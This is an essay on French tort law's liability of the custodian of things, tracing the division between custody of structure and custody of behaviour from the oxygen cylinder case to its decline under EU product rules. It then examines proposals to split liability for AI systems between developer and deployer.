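# Custody of structure and custody of behaviour in French tort law, and their use for AI liability

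## One custodian for each thing: French law up to the liquid oxygen decision of 1956

In French tort law, the custodian (*gardien*) of a thing must pay for the harm it causes to others, even if the custodian did nothing wrong. Custody (*garde*) means the power to use, direct and control the thing. Under the older rule, a thing has one custodian at a time, which is enough for most accidents. But some things injure people because of how they were made, and the person holding such a thing may have had no way to discover the internal defect. From the 1950s, French courts sometimes divided custody in such cases. The maker kept custody of structure (*garde de la structure*) and was liable for harm caused by the thing's internal make-up, while the holder had custody of behaviour (*garde du comportement*) and was liable for harm caused by the way it was used. Some French legal writers have since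 considered dividing custody of AI systems in the same way, between the developer who designs and trains a system and the deployer who puts it to use.

### Half a sentence in the Civil Code

That rule grew out of very little text. The first paragraph of article 1242 of the Civil Code, which was article 1384 until 2016, makes a person liable "not only for the damage one causes by one's own act" but also for damage done by people for whom one must answer, "or by things that one has in one's custody" (*des choses que l'on a sous sa garde*). According to Piret (1958), in *La responsabilité du fait des choses inanimées en droit français*, the drafters meant this paragraph to introduce the provisions that follow, which cover parents, employers, teachers, the owners of animals and the owners of collapsing buildings. As the comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand explains, judges had to choose between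 two readings. Either the opening words state a full principle of liability, which the listed cases illustrate, or they announce the list and have no force beyond it.

For about sixty-five years courts and scholars gave the words no force of their own. Piret credits their discovery to Faider, a prosecutor in Brussels, where the same code applied. A boiler explosion had killed or injured many workers, and at that time an injured worker had to prove the employer's fault to get compensation. Faider argued that the law presumed the employer at fault as the boiler's custodian. A Brussels court agreed in 1871. The appeal court also found against the employer, but only for faults that, Piret remarks, it had taken great effort to uncover. Belgium's highest court did not use the new reading until 1904.

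France had reached this result earlier in *Teffaine*, another boiler case, in which an explosion on a tug killed a mechanic. As Quimbee's *Guissez, Cousin & Oriolle v. Teffaine* recounts, the first court traced the explosion to a defectively welded pipe and dismissed the claim against Guissez and Cousin, the tug's owners, because nobody could show that they were at fault. The Paris court of appeal reversed. It held the owners liable to the victim's side and ordered Oriolle, who had built the machine, to indemnify them. On 16 June 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, upheld the owners' liability under article 1384. The owners could not escape liability by proving that the builder was at fault or that the defect was hidden.

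A statute of 1898 soon gave injured workers their own compensation scheme, so the new rule was no longer needed for the workplace accidents that had produced it. Courts instead applied it to road accidents. Lawyers meanwhile argued about its limits. *Teffaine* seemed to rest on a presumption of fault, which suggested that a custodian could rebut the presumption by proving careful conduct. Some wanted to confine the rule to dangerous things, or to defective things, or to things that nobody was guiding at the time.

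The Cour de cassation settled most of this on 13 February 1930, in *Jand'heur*. A lorry had knocked down and injured a girl, Lise Jand'heur, in April 1925. The appeal court had refused to apply article 1384 because it did not consider a moving vehicle under a driver's direction to be an act of the thing unless the vehicle was defective. She therefore had to prove the driver's fault. The Cour de cassation, sitting with its chambers joined, quashed that decision. It held that the article did not distinguish between things guided by a person and other things, and that the thing did not need an inherent defect, because article 1384 attaches liability to the custody of the thing and not to the thing itself. The court also replaced "presumption of fault" with "presumption of responsibility". A custodian could rebut it only by proving an accident beyond anyone's control (*cas fortuit* or *force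 majeure*) or some other outside cause for which the custodian was not answerable. Proving careful conduct, or that the cause remained unknown, was not enough.

Lawyers now call this strict liability (*responsabilité de plein droit*). Saleilles and Josserand, two of the scholars who had pressed for the change in the 1890s, justified making a careful person pay by appealing to risk: whoever profits from a thing should bear the dangers it creates. Piret doubted that the court had gone so far. He thought the judges still had in mind a kind of fault, a fault in custody, which means letting the thing escape one's mastery and do harm. He pointed to a 1947 decision in which the court refused to apply the presumption to a man who was insane. The disagreement matters for the law's later history because a theory of risk points towards whoever profits from a thing, while a theory of mastery points towards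 whoever could have kept it from doing harm.

### What the victim has to prove

According to Delebecque's *La responsabilité civile*, the victim must prove only damage, the act of a thing, and that someone had custody of that thing. Almost anything counts as a thing. Piret's examples from the case law include cliffs, locomotives, footballs, golf clubs, medical needles and bottles of liquid air. Statutes and older provisions make exceptions. A 1922 law sought by fire insurers requires proof of fault when a fire spreads from someone's property, and later statutes created separate regimes for road accidents in 1985 and defective products in 1998.

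The second element is that the thing must have played an active part in the harm. Courts presume that it did if it was moving and struck the victim, as Université d'Orléans' *La responsabilité du fait des choses* explains. If the thing was inert, the victim must show that it was in an abnormal position or had something wrong with it. Delebecque gives the example of a man who fell over a low concrete wall beside a shop's car park. The wall was in good condition, and its white paint stood out clearly against the dark tarmac. In 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld the rejection of his claim because the wall had played no active part in the fall.

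Once the victim has shown these things, the burden shifts to the custodian. The victim's own fault can also reduce or defeat the claim. For a few years after 1982, the Cour de cassation accepted only *force majeure* as a defence, even where the victim had been careless, but it later returned to its earlier position.

### Finding the custodian

*Jand'heur* tied liability to custody without defining custody. The Cour de cassation defined it in *Franck*, a case about a stolen car. The thief had caused a fatal accident, and the victim's side sued the owner. In 1936 the court's civil chamber held the owner liable because the owner still had the legal right to direct the car, whoever was driving. The court of appeal at Besançon, which heard the case next, refused to follow that ruling. On 2 December 1941 the joined chambers of the Cour de cassation agreed with the Besançon court, holding that an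 owner whom a thief had deprived of the use, direction and control of the car no longer had custody of it. Neither *Jand'heur* nor *Franck* made a manufacturer liable, although Delebecque describes both as doing so.

So custody is a matter of fact and does not follow legal title. It is not quite the same as physical possession either. When an employee drives the employer's van, the employer is still its custodian. Piret saw a practical reason for this, since a rule based on physical control would often have left the victim with a defendant who could not pay. The Mazeaud brothers, who wrote a leading treatise, described the custodian as the person with intellectual direction of the thing, the one who gives the orders.

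French courts presume that the owner is the custodian until the owner proves otherwise, which helps victims, who can rarely know who controlled the thing. Owners usually rebut the presumption by showing that custody passed to someone else, such as a borrower, a tenant or a person storing the thing. The results depend heavily on detail. A neighbour who borrows a ladder takes custody of it, but a worker using the employer's ladder does not. A shopper takes custody of a supermarket trolley. A car owner who lets a friend drive but sits in the next seat keeps custody. The owners of a gun that an eleven-year-old used without their knowledge also kept custody, because they could have secured the weapon or locked the room.

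Custody is transferred as a whole. Université d'Orléans calls it single and indivisible. For example, the driver of a car has custody of its doors even when a passenger opens one. Several people can share custody, as spouses do with a jointly owned lawnmower or a group of youths with the cigarettes they throw away, but they hold the same powers together. On this view, one person cannot have custody of one aspect of a thing while someone else has custody of another.

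### The custodian and the hidden defect

A custodian is liable even if the thing fails because of a flaw that the custodian could not have seen. An outside cause must lie outside both the thing and the custodian's conduct, and a bad weld or a weak glass wall is part of the thing. In *Teffaine*, the court had already expressly rejected the excuse that a flaw was hidden. The same result follows from *Jand'heur*. Under that decision, a custodian remains liable when the cause of the accident is unknown, so it would be odd to excuse one because the cause was known but had been hard to find. In the Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), an employee injured when a cider bottle exploded in a shop likewise did not have to show that the explosion had come from anything outside the bottle.

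This is defensible if one considers only the victim and the custodian. The victim has no connection to the thing and usually cannot examine it. The custodian chose to use it, can insure, and may be able to recover the money from the maker, as the tug's owners did from Oriolle. But recovery is uncertain, because the maker may be insolvent or hard to identify, and the custodian must bring and prove the claim.

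A harder difficulty arises when this rule is combined with the rule on transfer. Paul Esmein, a law professor who commented on many of these decisions, wrote that the courts treat as custodian the person who can prevent an accident by prudence and skill, which is why a borrower or a tenant becomes custodian. The Supreme Court of Louisiana quoted his note at length in *Ross v. La Coste De Monterville* (1987), because Louisiana took its own provision from the French code. The note makes an exception for defects, since prudence and skill are no help against a flaw sealed inside a metal container. Yet under *Franck* the person who receives the container becomes its custodian and is liable for the flaw. A buyer whom the thing injures is in a worse position still, because the law presumes that the owner is the custodian, and so the buyer seems to have no one else to sue as custodian. Université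 d'Orléans observes that the ordinary test of custody works badly when the manufacturer is the one who ought to be liable.

### The exploding cylinder

This difficulty reached the Cour de cassation in a case named after a company, L'Oxygène liquide. The company had filled cylinders with oxygen and sent them to a customer by carrier. During delivery, one cylinder exploded and injured people. The company no longer held the cylinders, and those who did had neither filled nor opened them.

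The court of appeal took the ordinary approach to transfer and treated custody as having passed with the cylinders to the party who held them when they exploded.

On 5 January 1956 the second civil chamber of the Cour de cassation quashed that decision. It started from the familiar definition, which links liability to the use of a thing and to the powers of supervision and control over it. It held that the appeal judges should have asked whether the holder, to whom custody had supposedly passed, had both the use of the cylinder and the power to supervise and control all its elements (*tous les éléments*). The particular nature of the containers and the way they had been prepared for transport made that inquiry necessary. Because the judges had not made it, their finding that custody had been transferred had no sufficient legal basis.

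The Cour de cassation reviews the law and leaves the facts to the lower courts, so its judgment did not make the company liable but sent the dispute to a second court of appeal to answer a new question. That court found that L'Oxygène liquide had remained the custodian, and on 10 June 1960 the Cour de cassation rejected the company's challenge. It held that an owner who entrusts a thing to someone else stays responsible for it unless that person also received every possibility of preventing the harm it might cause. Since the law presumed the owner to be custodian, any doubt about who had custody counted against the company.

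The support for dividing custody in the 1956 judgment comes from the words "all its elements", although the judgment does not use the terms "structure" or "behaviour". A carrier decides how to lift, stack and drive a cylinder but does not control the metal, the valve or the pressure of the gas. If custody requires control of every element, a person who controls only the handling cannot have full custody, and it is easy to infer that the rest stayed with whoever filled the cylinder. The carrier would then be liable for dropping the cylinder on someone's foot, and the company that filled it would be liable if it burst. Berthold Goldman had proposed such a division in the 1940s, and readers of the judgment soon saw his theory in it.

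The wording also allows a more cautious reading. The court asked the same question as in *Franck*, whether custody had been transferred, but made the transfer harder to prove. On that reading, L'Oxygène liquide remained the only custodian throughout, of the cylinder's handling as well as its contents. The 1960 formula fits this reading at least as well, since under it an owner either stays responsible or ceases to be. Both readings make the company liable for the explosion. They give different results if the carrier drops a sound cylinder. If custody is divided, the carrier is liable as custodian, whereas if the company kept sole custody, it would be liable for the carrier's clumsiness.

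## Goldman's theory and its decline in the courts, 1946 to 2020

Berthold Goldman distinguished custody of structure from custody of behaviour in his 1946 thesis on how to identify the custodian of an inanimate thing. He returned to the distinction in a 1961 essay for a volume honouring the jurist Paul Roubier. According to later writers, his argument starts from use, direction and control, the powers that make someone a custodian. One person usually holds all three. Someone who borrows a ladder, for example, can inspect it and decide where to lean it. With a sealed, factory-made object, such as the oxygen cylinders, the powers are split between the maker and the holder. Université d'Orléans describes the maker's power as control over how the thing is made, which survives the sale, and the holder's power as one of use, such as throwing an oxygen bottle at someone.

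Two car accidents that Coffinet-Frétigny (2008) discusses in another context, in *L'indemnisation des dommages causés par une chose en matière contractuelle*, illustrate the difference between custody of structure and custody of behaviour. In one, a car hits another vehicle because its defective brakes fail. In the other, a car with no defect causes a crash because its driver overtakes dangerously. More careful driving would have prevented only the second accident. Goldman thought that liability should follow the power to prevent the harm, which is also the reason Esmein gave for treating a borrower as custodian. If a borrower is liable for careless handling for that reason, the manufacturer is liable for defective brakes for the same reason.

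The theory also helped injured buyers, who under the older rule had no other custodian to sue. According to Université d'Orléans, the courts divided custody so that, for example, the owner of a television that imploded could sue the manufacturer.

But the theory stretches the word "custody". A manufacturer that sold a bottle two years ago cannot inspect it, take it back at will or stop anyone from leaving it in the sun. Treating its past power over the bottle as custody makes the manufacturer liable for how it made the bottle, whereas under *Franck*, custody depended on who controlled the thing when the accident happened.

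### Bottles, televisions and cigarettes

According to Université d'Orléans, the courts applied the division only to things that had both their own dynamism (*dynamisme propre*), meaning a capacity to act dangerously by themselves, and a hidden manufacturing defect. Gas bottles and imploding televisions are the standard examples. Vial (2022), in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle et responsabilité civile*, cites decisions of 5 June 1971, 3 October 1979 and 24 May 1984 in which the Cour de cassation held someone other than the apparent holder liable because the thing had its "own and dangerous dynamism", or a dynamism that could show itself dangerously.

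This limit makes some sense, because a thing's own dynamism is a rough sign that handling had little to do with the accident. A pressurised bottle can burst on a shelf with nobody near it, while nearly every hammer accident involves the user's conduct.

The best-known application after the oxygen case is a decision of the first civil chamber on 12 November 1975, which concerned a bottle of fizzy water and was annotated by the law professor Geneviève Viney. Delebecque treats it as the court's acceptance of the theory, with the manufacturer as custodian of the structure and the owner as custodian of the behaviour. The bottle holds gas under pressure, and the owner can do little except carry it and open it.

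The courts were less strict in other cases. Vial cites decisions of 1969 and 1976 that applied the same reasoning to things that were not dangerous in themselves, and others that gave custody of structure to a company with no real control over the thing. Courts also extended the idea from things to people. In *Location de véhicule avec chauffeur*, Jourdain (2007) points to decisions of 1962 and 1969 on drivers whom one business had hired out to another. When the two businesses shared authority over the driver, the one whose orders had caused the damage was liable.

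On 20 November 2003, the second civil chamber refused to divide custody of a cigarette in a case brought against SEITA, the French tobacco company, by the family of a smoker who had died of cancer. The refusal fits the requirement of own dynamism, since a cigarette does nothing until somebody lights it. It fits Goldman's reasoning less well, because SEITA decided what went into the cigarette and a smoker cannot make the smoke harmless by handling it differently. Under a test based only on the power to prevent harm, a court would have had to ask how much of the danger came from the product's composition and how much from the decision to keep smoking. A court that required own dynamism could avoid that question.

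### When nobody knows why it exploded

Under *Jand'heur*, a custodian is liable even if the cause of the accident remains unknown. When custody is split between structure and behaviour, the court needs to know the cause, because each custodian is liable for only one kind. If a bottle explodes and the fragments don't show why, the manufacturer can blame the handling and the holder can blame the glass.

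A court can fall back on the presumption that the owner is the custodian. In the oxygen litigation this worked against the company, which owned the cylinders. After a sale it works against the buyer, who must show that the cause was internal, often when the explosion has destroyed the evidence. A court could instead presume that a thing with its own dynamism exploded because of its structure, and leave the manufacturer to prove mishandling. That would help the buyer, but courts would then decide many cases by classifying the thing, before anyone had examined the accident.

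Some causes also don't fit clearly into either kind of custody. In the case Jourdain discusses, an explosion destroyed a hotel-restaurant while a lorry was delivering propane to it. The experts blamed the driver, who had not followed the safety procedure for unloading, so pressure built up and burst a hose. The hose was already worn, which the driver had failed to report. In 2006 the Cour de cassation agreed that the lorry's owner, who had hired it out with the driver, was still its custodian. The hirer chose the loads, loading points and routes, but these choices concerned the deliveries, not the lorry itself.

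The owner was responsible for both the maintenance and the driving, so nobody had to separate the worn hose from the bad procedure. If the hirer had supplied the driver, it would be hard to say whether a court should blame the manufacturer, the person responsible for maintenance or the person who opened the valve. The hose is part of the lorry's structure, but it wore out through use, and a careful user would have replaced it.

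This problem gets worse over time because, if the manufacturer's custody survives the sale, the theory sets no date on which it ends. Over twenty years, a cylinder may get a new valve and hundreds of refills, perhaps from different companies, each of which has had some control over its contents.

Victims do not have to sue both custodians, but it would be prudent to. Once custody is divided, a holder can plead a hidden defect, an excuse that *Teffaine* had refused, because the defect is now in someone else's custody. Much of the theory's appeal depends on which victim one has in mind. An injured buyer gains a defendant, but an injured passer-by may lose the most convenient one and have to pursue a distant manufacturer and pay for an expert's report.

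### Does fault come back in?

Vial quotes the law professor Luc Grynbaum's objection that dividing custody brings a subjective inquiry back into an objective regime and needlessly complicates it. A custodian's liability is strict, so the court should not need to ask how anyone behaved, but the division makes it look for the person who could have prevented the harm. Vial agrees, and points to the test that the Cour de cassation used in 1993 in the *Montigny-lès-Metz* case, which made custody depend on an effective capacity to detect a thing's flaws and prevent the danger. Asking whether someone could have found a flaw is close to asking whether they were careless not to find it.

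The history of the case law also supports the objection. The court declined to hold an insane man liable in 1947, but from 1964 onwards it accepted that people without discernment could be custodians, in decisions that Vial also cites. Such people can hardly prevent a danger they cannot understand, so if they can still be custodians, prevention no longer seems to be a purpose of the law.

A good reply is that asking who was in a position to prevent a harm is different from asking whether that person took enough care. The first question identifies the defendant. Once a court has decided that the bottler controls the inside of the bottle, the bottler is liable even if its factory was spotless and no test could have revealed the crack. Asking about factual power was also not new, since *Franck* had already required it.

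This reply works when courts ask about roles, such as bottlers and shoppers or television manufacturers and viewers, but less well when they ask what a particular holder could have detected. A professional gas distributor might then have custody of a flaw that a householder would not, and the parties would argue about training, inspections and warnings, much as they do in a negligence case. The requirement that a thing have its own dynamism more or less kept courts asking about roles. The courts made Grynbaum's objection harder to answer when they relaxed that requirement for things that were not dangerous in themselves.

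### The rules on defective products

A separate European regime made much of this argument unnecessary. In July 1985 the Council of the European Communities adopted Directive 85/374, which makes a producer liable for harm caused by a product that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. France wrote the directive into its Civil Code almost thirteen years later, by a law of 19 May 1998 (Knetsch 2022, *France*).

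That law makes the manufacturer directly liable, so courts don't have to treat it as still having custody of a bottle it has sold. The law covers movable things generally, so claimants don't have to show that the product has its own dynamism. Injured buyers and passers-by can both use it. Custody of structure was already partly redundant before this law. Université d'Orléans notes that it overlapped with the manufacturer's contractual duty of safety, whose breach could also give people outside the contract a claim.

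The new regime is in some ways less favourable to victims. They have to prove a defect, whereas a custodian can be liable without one. Under the directive, they have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, and the producer's liability ends ten years after the product went into circulation. The ten-year limit settles how long a manufacturer stays liable, which Goldman's theory leaves open.

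The directive also let states give producers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and France adopted it. Knetsch describes a case in which a fifteen-month-old girl developed severe neurological disorders after eating raw-milk Camembert contaminated with bacteria. The trial judges found the cheese defective but dismissed the claim because the dairy could not have detected the bacteria during manufacture, and the Cour de cassation upheld that result in May 2021. Knetsch knew of no earlier case since 1998 in which French courts had accepted the defence. If the girl's parents had instead sued the dairy as custodian of the cheese, it could not have used this defence, but they would have had to persuade the court that the cheese had its own dynamism.

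### A ground other than defect

Victims therefore had reasons to prefer custody of structure even after 1998. Article 13 of the directive, which preserves victims' rights under other rules of liability, determined whether they could still choose it. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that article in *González Sánchez* on 25 April 2002. The claimant said a blood transfusion in Spain had infected her with hepatitis C, and she wanted to rely on an older Spanish consumer law that was more favourable to her than the rules implementing the directive. The court held that a state could not keep a general system of product liability different from the directive's. Victims can bring other claims only if those claims rest on a different ground, such as fault or a warranty against hidden defects.

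The court was equally strict with France. According to UNJF, a French consortium for online legal education, it found that France had breached the directive by compensating damage below 500 euros, which gave victims more than the directive allowed.

In theory, custody of structure might pass the test. *Jand'heur* attached liability to custody and required no defect, so custody is arguably a separate ground of liability, as fault is. A claim can also survive even if it involves a defect, as the court's example of a warranty against hidden defects shows.

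The argument is still weak. A warranty rests on what a seller owes a buyer under their contract, whereas custody of structure needs no contract and, in the cases that mattered, made a manufacturer strictly liable to anyone hurt by a flaw inside its product. That is hard to distinguish from what the directive does. Without the internal flaw, the manufacturer would not be liable for anything as custodian of the structure. Université d'Orléans concludes that divided custody disappeared after *González Sánchez*, and attributes this less to the French law of 1998 than to the victim's loss of any choice between the two regimes. A companion chapter, *Les régimes spéciaux de responsabilité délictuelle du fait de certaines choses*, explains that victims lost this choice because the legislature has decided how producers and victims should share the cost, and a claim under the general law would upset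 that balance.

French case law supports the same conclusion. After a power surge damaged a farm building, the claimants relied on liability for things, but the appeal court applied the product rules. The claimants objected that article 9 of the directive covers only property for private use, so the general law should still govern damage to a farm building. On 11 July 2018 the Cour de cassation (2018) rejected that argument because the French legislature had extended the product rules to professional property. The product rules therefore displaced the general rule on things even where the directive did not require it. The ruling did not specifically concern custody of structure, but a claim about a product's internal flaw seems unlikely to fare better than one about a power surge.

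The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-21.180* (2023) applied a similar test to fault, which the EU court had expressly named as a separate ground. A victim may rely on fault only if it is distinct from the product's lack of safety. If even fault must be distinct from the defect, a custody claim based on the defect alone is unlikely to succeed.

The directive does not protect the holder, because it concerns producers and, in some cases, suppliers. A passer-by can still sue the person who had custody of the bottle. If custody is no longer divided, that person is again liable for hidden flaws, as the tug's owners were in 1896. Custody of structure could still matter outside the product rules, for instance with buildings and other immovable things, but the cases that had made Goldman's theory persuasive involved bottles and cylinders.

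### The reform texts

The French government published a draft reform of civil liability in March 2017, and senators introduced bill no. 678 on 29 July 2020. Both texts kept a single definition of the custodian instead of writing divided custody into the Civil Code. The custodian is the person who has the use, control and direction of the thing "at the moment of the harmful event", and the owner is still presumed to be that person. A manufacturer that sold the thing long before the accident would rarely fit this definition. Both texts also limit the rule to tangible things (*choses corporelles*), which article 1242 does not do. Neither had become law when Knetsch wrote in 2022 that the reform had reached a dead end during the pandemic.

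Vial nevertheless finds a trace of Goldman's theory in the Senate bill. Under the bill, if a thing was not moving, or did not touch the person or property it harmed, the victim would have to prove either its defect (*vice*) or that its position, state or behaviour (*comportement*) was abnormal. Vial thinks these words seem to endorse a form of divided custody, and worries that they would impose an unspoken duty of care on whoever has custody of the behaviour.

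The resemblance to Goldman's theory is mostly verbal. The words appear in the bill's paragraph on how a victim proves that the thing played an active part in the harm, while a separate paragraph identifies the custodian and makes no such distinction. "Behaviour" there means what the thing itself did, whereas Goldman meant how its holder used it. Vial also gives a simpler explanation for the word. The bill would apply the same article to animals, and in 2019 the Cour de cassation found abnormal behaviour in unleashed dogs that ran down a bank and made horses bolt.

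## Proposals to divide custody of AI between developer and deployer, 2014 to 2026

French courts had largely stopped dividing custody by the time French lawyers began to write about AI, but AI systems revive the problem that the oxygen cylinder had posed, because it is again hard to find one person who has use, direction and control. A firm that runs a warehouse robot uses it to move boxes, while the developer may use it to gather data for its next model. The firm directs the robot by giving it tasks, and the developer directs it by setting the rules it follows when carrying them out. The developer can prevent harm through the code, the training data and later updates, while the firm can limit harm afterwards by switching the robot off.

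Some writers doubt that anyone controls such a machine. The law professor Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade argued in 2016 that a machine whose programming no longer fixes its actions would escape human control, which would rule out custody. Guegan (2016), in *L'élévation des robots à la vie juridique*, imagines an android that goes shopping unasked and injures someone on the way. Its owner hardly has the full mastery that custody is supposed to require. Guegan quotes the lawyer Etienne Wéry, who calls autonomy "the antithesis of custody".

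If that is right, a victim might be left with no custodian to sue. According to Guegan, an owner can rebut the presumption of custody by proving that they lost it, without showing who acquired it. An owner might therefore rebut the presumption by persuading a court that a robot had acted beyond anyone's power.

But the argument probably rules out too many custodians. People without discernment can be custodians, even though they may have no more mastery over a thing than the android's owner has. And a robot that makes an unexpected turn is still working for its owner, unlike the stolen car in *Franck*.

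Dividing custody could avoid the problem, because it does not require the deployer to control everything. A robot also fits fairly well with the courts' old requirement that a thing have its own dynamism, since it can injure someone while nobody is touching it.

### Who proposes the split

Later French legal writers cite a 2014 article on robots by Grégoire Loiseau and Matthieu Bourgeois for the view that the designer should have custody of the structure and the user custody of the behaviour. Vial cites it for a different point, that a robot can escape its supposed custodian's supervision.

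The clearest recent statement is in a practitioners' book from 2025 or later. Editions ENI's *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA* suggests treating the designer of an AI system as custodian of its structure and the user as custodian of its behaviour. It adds that where a thing has its own dynamism, a court may hold the custodian of the structure liable "instead of" the custodian of the behaviour. The chapter then raises two difficulties. The first is that software may not be a "thing". The second is that it seems undesirable to make a custodian with very little power over a system pay for all the harm it does, when the designer has more control and more money. The second difficulty is an argument against making the deployer sole custodian, so it supports the split.

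Vial goes less far, writing that an AI system's own dynamism might allow a court to separate the manufacturer's custody from the user's, which he calls a possible "original interpretation". He limits this interpretation to systems that count as tangible things, and rejects it as a general solution because it would bring back the hidden search for fault that Grynbaum had criticised.

Other writers would place liability on a single party. Lémy Godefroy argued in 2017 that users do not direct something that behaves automatically, since the algorithm carries out the instructions originally programmed into it. If so, the developer controls both the structure and the behaviour, which leaves no basis for dividing custody.

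This objection depends partly on the same ambiguity in the word "behaviour" as Vial's reading of the Senate bill. In Goldman's terms, much of what an AI system does by itself comes from its structure, but a deployer who chooses where a robot goes, whom it works near and when a person supervises it is still responsible for those choices. Even so, Godefroy's point shows how uneven the division would be. The more autonomous a system is, the more accidents come from its structure and the fewer fall under the deployer's custody.

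Mendoza-Caminade looked instead to the rule on animals in article 1243 of the Civil Code, which makes an animal's owner, or the person using it, liable even if it has strayed or escaped. A formula in Jean-Sébastien Borghetti's 2017 article on accidents caused by autonomous AI leads to a similar result, since it treats as custodian whoever takes the initiative in operating the thing, even if they later lose mastery of it. Vial found the comparison with animals less helpful than it looked, because an animal's escape does not transfer custody. The rule therefore depends on someone already having custody, and with AI it is unclear who that is.

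### Keeping a single custodian

Pouget (2019), in *La réparation du dommage impliquant une intelligence artificielle*, thinks the general rule of liability for things is adequate for AI without an analogy to animals or a division of custody. He keeps one custodian and reinterprets the three powers of use, direction and control. A person uses an intelligent thing if they benefit from what it does. They direct it by giving it instructions or, since it can learn, by educating it. They control it if it is their job to manage and prevent the risks that arise from its instructions and its learning. Being able to deactivate it, at least temporarily, counts in favour of control.

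These definitions make it hard for a deployer to deny custody. Pouget applies them even to a dependent person with a care robot, despite Mendoza-Caminade's remark that the robot then seems to have custody of the user. He answers that the law's purpose is to compensate victims, and that insurance could make the result fairer to the person who has to pay.

But the definitions do not justify making the deployer the only custodian. A developer who trained the system also educated it, and one who sends it safety updates is also managing its risks. In practice, the presumption that the owner is the custodian would settle most cases. Pouget accepts that a thing's complexity can prevent custody from passing to the person who receives it. He expects this to matter less in business, where firms should hand intelligent things only to people qualified to use them.

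Pouget also considers a custodian who lets an outsider teach the system something that later causes an accident. He would free the custodian from all liability if the teaching was unforeseeable, irresistible and external. He doubts that regular or scheduled lessons could be unforeseeable, but thinks that material far outside the system's usual subjects might be. Secret teaching would suggest that the custodian had failed to supervise the system. A custodian with good reason to think the teacher competent might escape liability, but one who had judged the teacher's skills carelessly would not.

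That looks much like an inquiry into negligence, so Grynbaum's objection applies to this version of single custody too. It is also doubtful that the teaching remains an outside cause, because by the time of the accident what the system learned has become part of it, like the builder's bad weld in *Teffaine*.

Guegan also assumes a single custodian, and considers preserving the owner's mastery by having the robot ask for permission before each task, for instance by sending a code to the owner's phone. Guegan notes a drawback, which is that a robot looking after an elderly person must be able to call for help when the person has fallen and cannot answer.

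### Is software a thing?

All these theories require a thing, whether one person has custody of it or two. Pouget argues that article 1242 covers every form of AI that no special regime governs, including software with no physical form. He cites as precedent a Paris trial court's ruling of 27 February 1991, which applied the rule to a television image. He also quotes Grynbaum's view that liability for intangible things remains largely theoretical, because a victim can usually sue the person behind the thing for fault.

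Vial, by contrast, considers the requirement of a tangible thing almost enough by itself to exclude AI systems from the article, apart from those built into robots. Editions ENI reports that courts are very reluctant to apply the rule to intangible things, but notes that some scholars favour doing so and that the Code does not forbid it. The chapter also rejects treating the server as the thing, because the harm follows from the system's programming or training and the server only hosts the system.

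One trial court's decision about a television image is weak support for extending the rule to all software. For many physical accidents, however, it matters little whether software is a thing. A robot that runs into someone is plainly a thing, and under *Jand'heur* the victim does not have to say whether a wheel or the code caused the accident. The same reasoning could cover a program that makes a lift door close on a passenger. It does not help someone harmed by a wrong diagnosis on a screen or an automated refusal of credit. If software is not a thing, nobody has custody of it, so that victim would gain nothing from dividing custody between developer and deployer.

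### Learning, updates and supply chains

Goldman's examples were things whose internal make-up was largely fixed when they left the factory. An AI system may change after delivery, and what it learns could count as either structure or behaviour. It is stored inside the system, where the deployer may be no more able to inspect it than the carrier could inspect the oxygen cylinder. But the deployer may have supplied the data, chosen the setting in which the system learned, or corrected it daily. Pouget's view that educating a system is a way of directing it suggests that this kind of learning falls under custody of behaviour.

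It seems better to ask who chose the training material and who could have tested or reversed the result. If a developer retrains a model on data from a thousand customers and sends them all the new version, what the model learned is part of its structure, even though every customer contributed to it. If one customer retrains its own copy on its own recordings, that customer has changed the structure and should be responsible for the change. This approach does not always assign structure to the developer and behaviour to the deployer, but it keeps Goldman's reason for dividing them that way.

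Developers will object that they do not control what a system learns after release. They could point to a 2007 case in which passengers sued a flying club that could be liable only as custodian of the aircraft's structure. The aircraft had been in perfect condition at take-off, and a developer might likewise say that its model was sound when delivered. This defence is persuasive if the developer released the model for anyone to download and has no access to the copies, but much weaker if it still sends updates. Anne-Sophie Choné-Grimaldi and Philippe Glaser observed in 2018 that the manufacturer or designer, rather than the user, has the competence to change a robot's program through updates. A developer with that power has a better claim to be called a custodian than a bottler does, because it can still act on the thing at the time of the accident.

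Custody does not depend on what the custodian intended, so a developer also cannot avoid it just by saying that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. The Cour de cassation accepted a similar argument from a search engine operator in 2013, but that case concerned fault. The engine's automatic suggestions had put a company's name beside an insulting word, and the court held that a process with random results did not express the operator's will.

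Editions ENI also raises the possibility that a system has rewritten so much of its own program that even its creator has lost control of it. Neither developer nor deployer could then have taken any specific step to prevent the harm, so a theory that assigns liability according to the power to prevent harm offers little basis for choosing between them. A theory of risk would still provide a basis for liability, because the developer chose to build the system, the deployer chose to run it, and both expected to profit.

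Custody is also hard to assign when several companies contribute to one system. One may supply a general model, another the training data, a third the application and a fourth the robot's body. They cannot share custody as the joint owners of a lawnmower do, because each has different powers over a different part. A court could give custody of the whole structure to the company that assembles and sells the finished system, much as a bottler is responsible for glass it bought from someone else, and that company could then try to recover from its suppliers. The victim would not have to trace the error through the supply chain, but a small assembler might end up paying for the mistakes of a very large model developer that it could neither inspect nor bargain with.

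### Vial's regime graded by autonomy

Vial proposes a statute that would replace custody for AI systems with strict liability graded by how much control the user has. Before a system entered service, its developer would have to declare it to the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, or obtain the CNIL's approval. The system's class would determine who pays if it injures a third party.

| Class of system | What the deployer controls | Who pays an outsider if nobody proves a design defect |
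|---|---|---|
| First degree | The data, the handling of results, and both stopping and changing the system's action | Deployer |
| Second degree | The handling of results, and both stopping and changing the system's action | Developer and deployer, half each |
| Third degree | The handling of results, and stopping the system's action | Developer and deployer, with the larger share on the developer |
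| Fully autonomous | Neither the system's learning nor its action | Developer |

In the second and third degrees, the victim could claim the whole sum from either party, and the two would then divide it between themselves. Vial gives 75 and 25 per cent as an example for the third degree. If someone proves a design defect, the developer alone is liable, whatever the class. If nobody can identify the developer, the supplier takes its place, and an outsider can claim against the deployer if the supplier is also unknown. A supplier or deployer in that position has three months to name someone further up the supply chain. *Force majeure* is a complete defence, and the victim's own fault can reduce or defeat the claim. Vial makes developers fully liable for fully autonomous systems partly to discourage them from building any.

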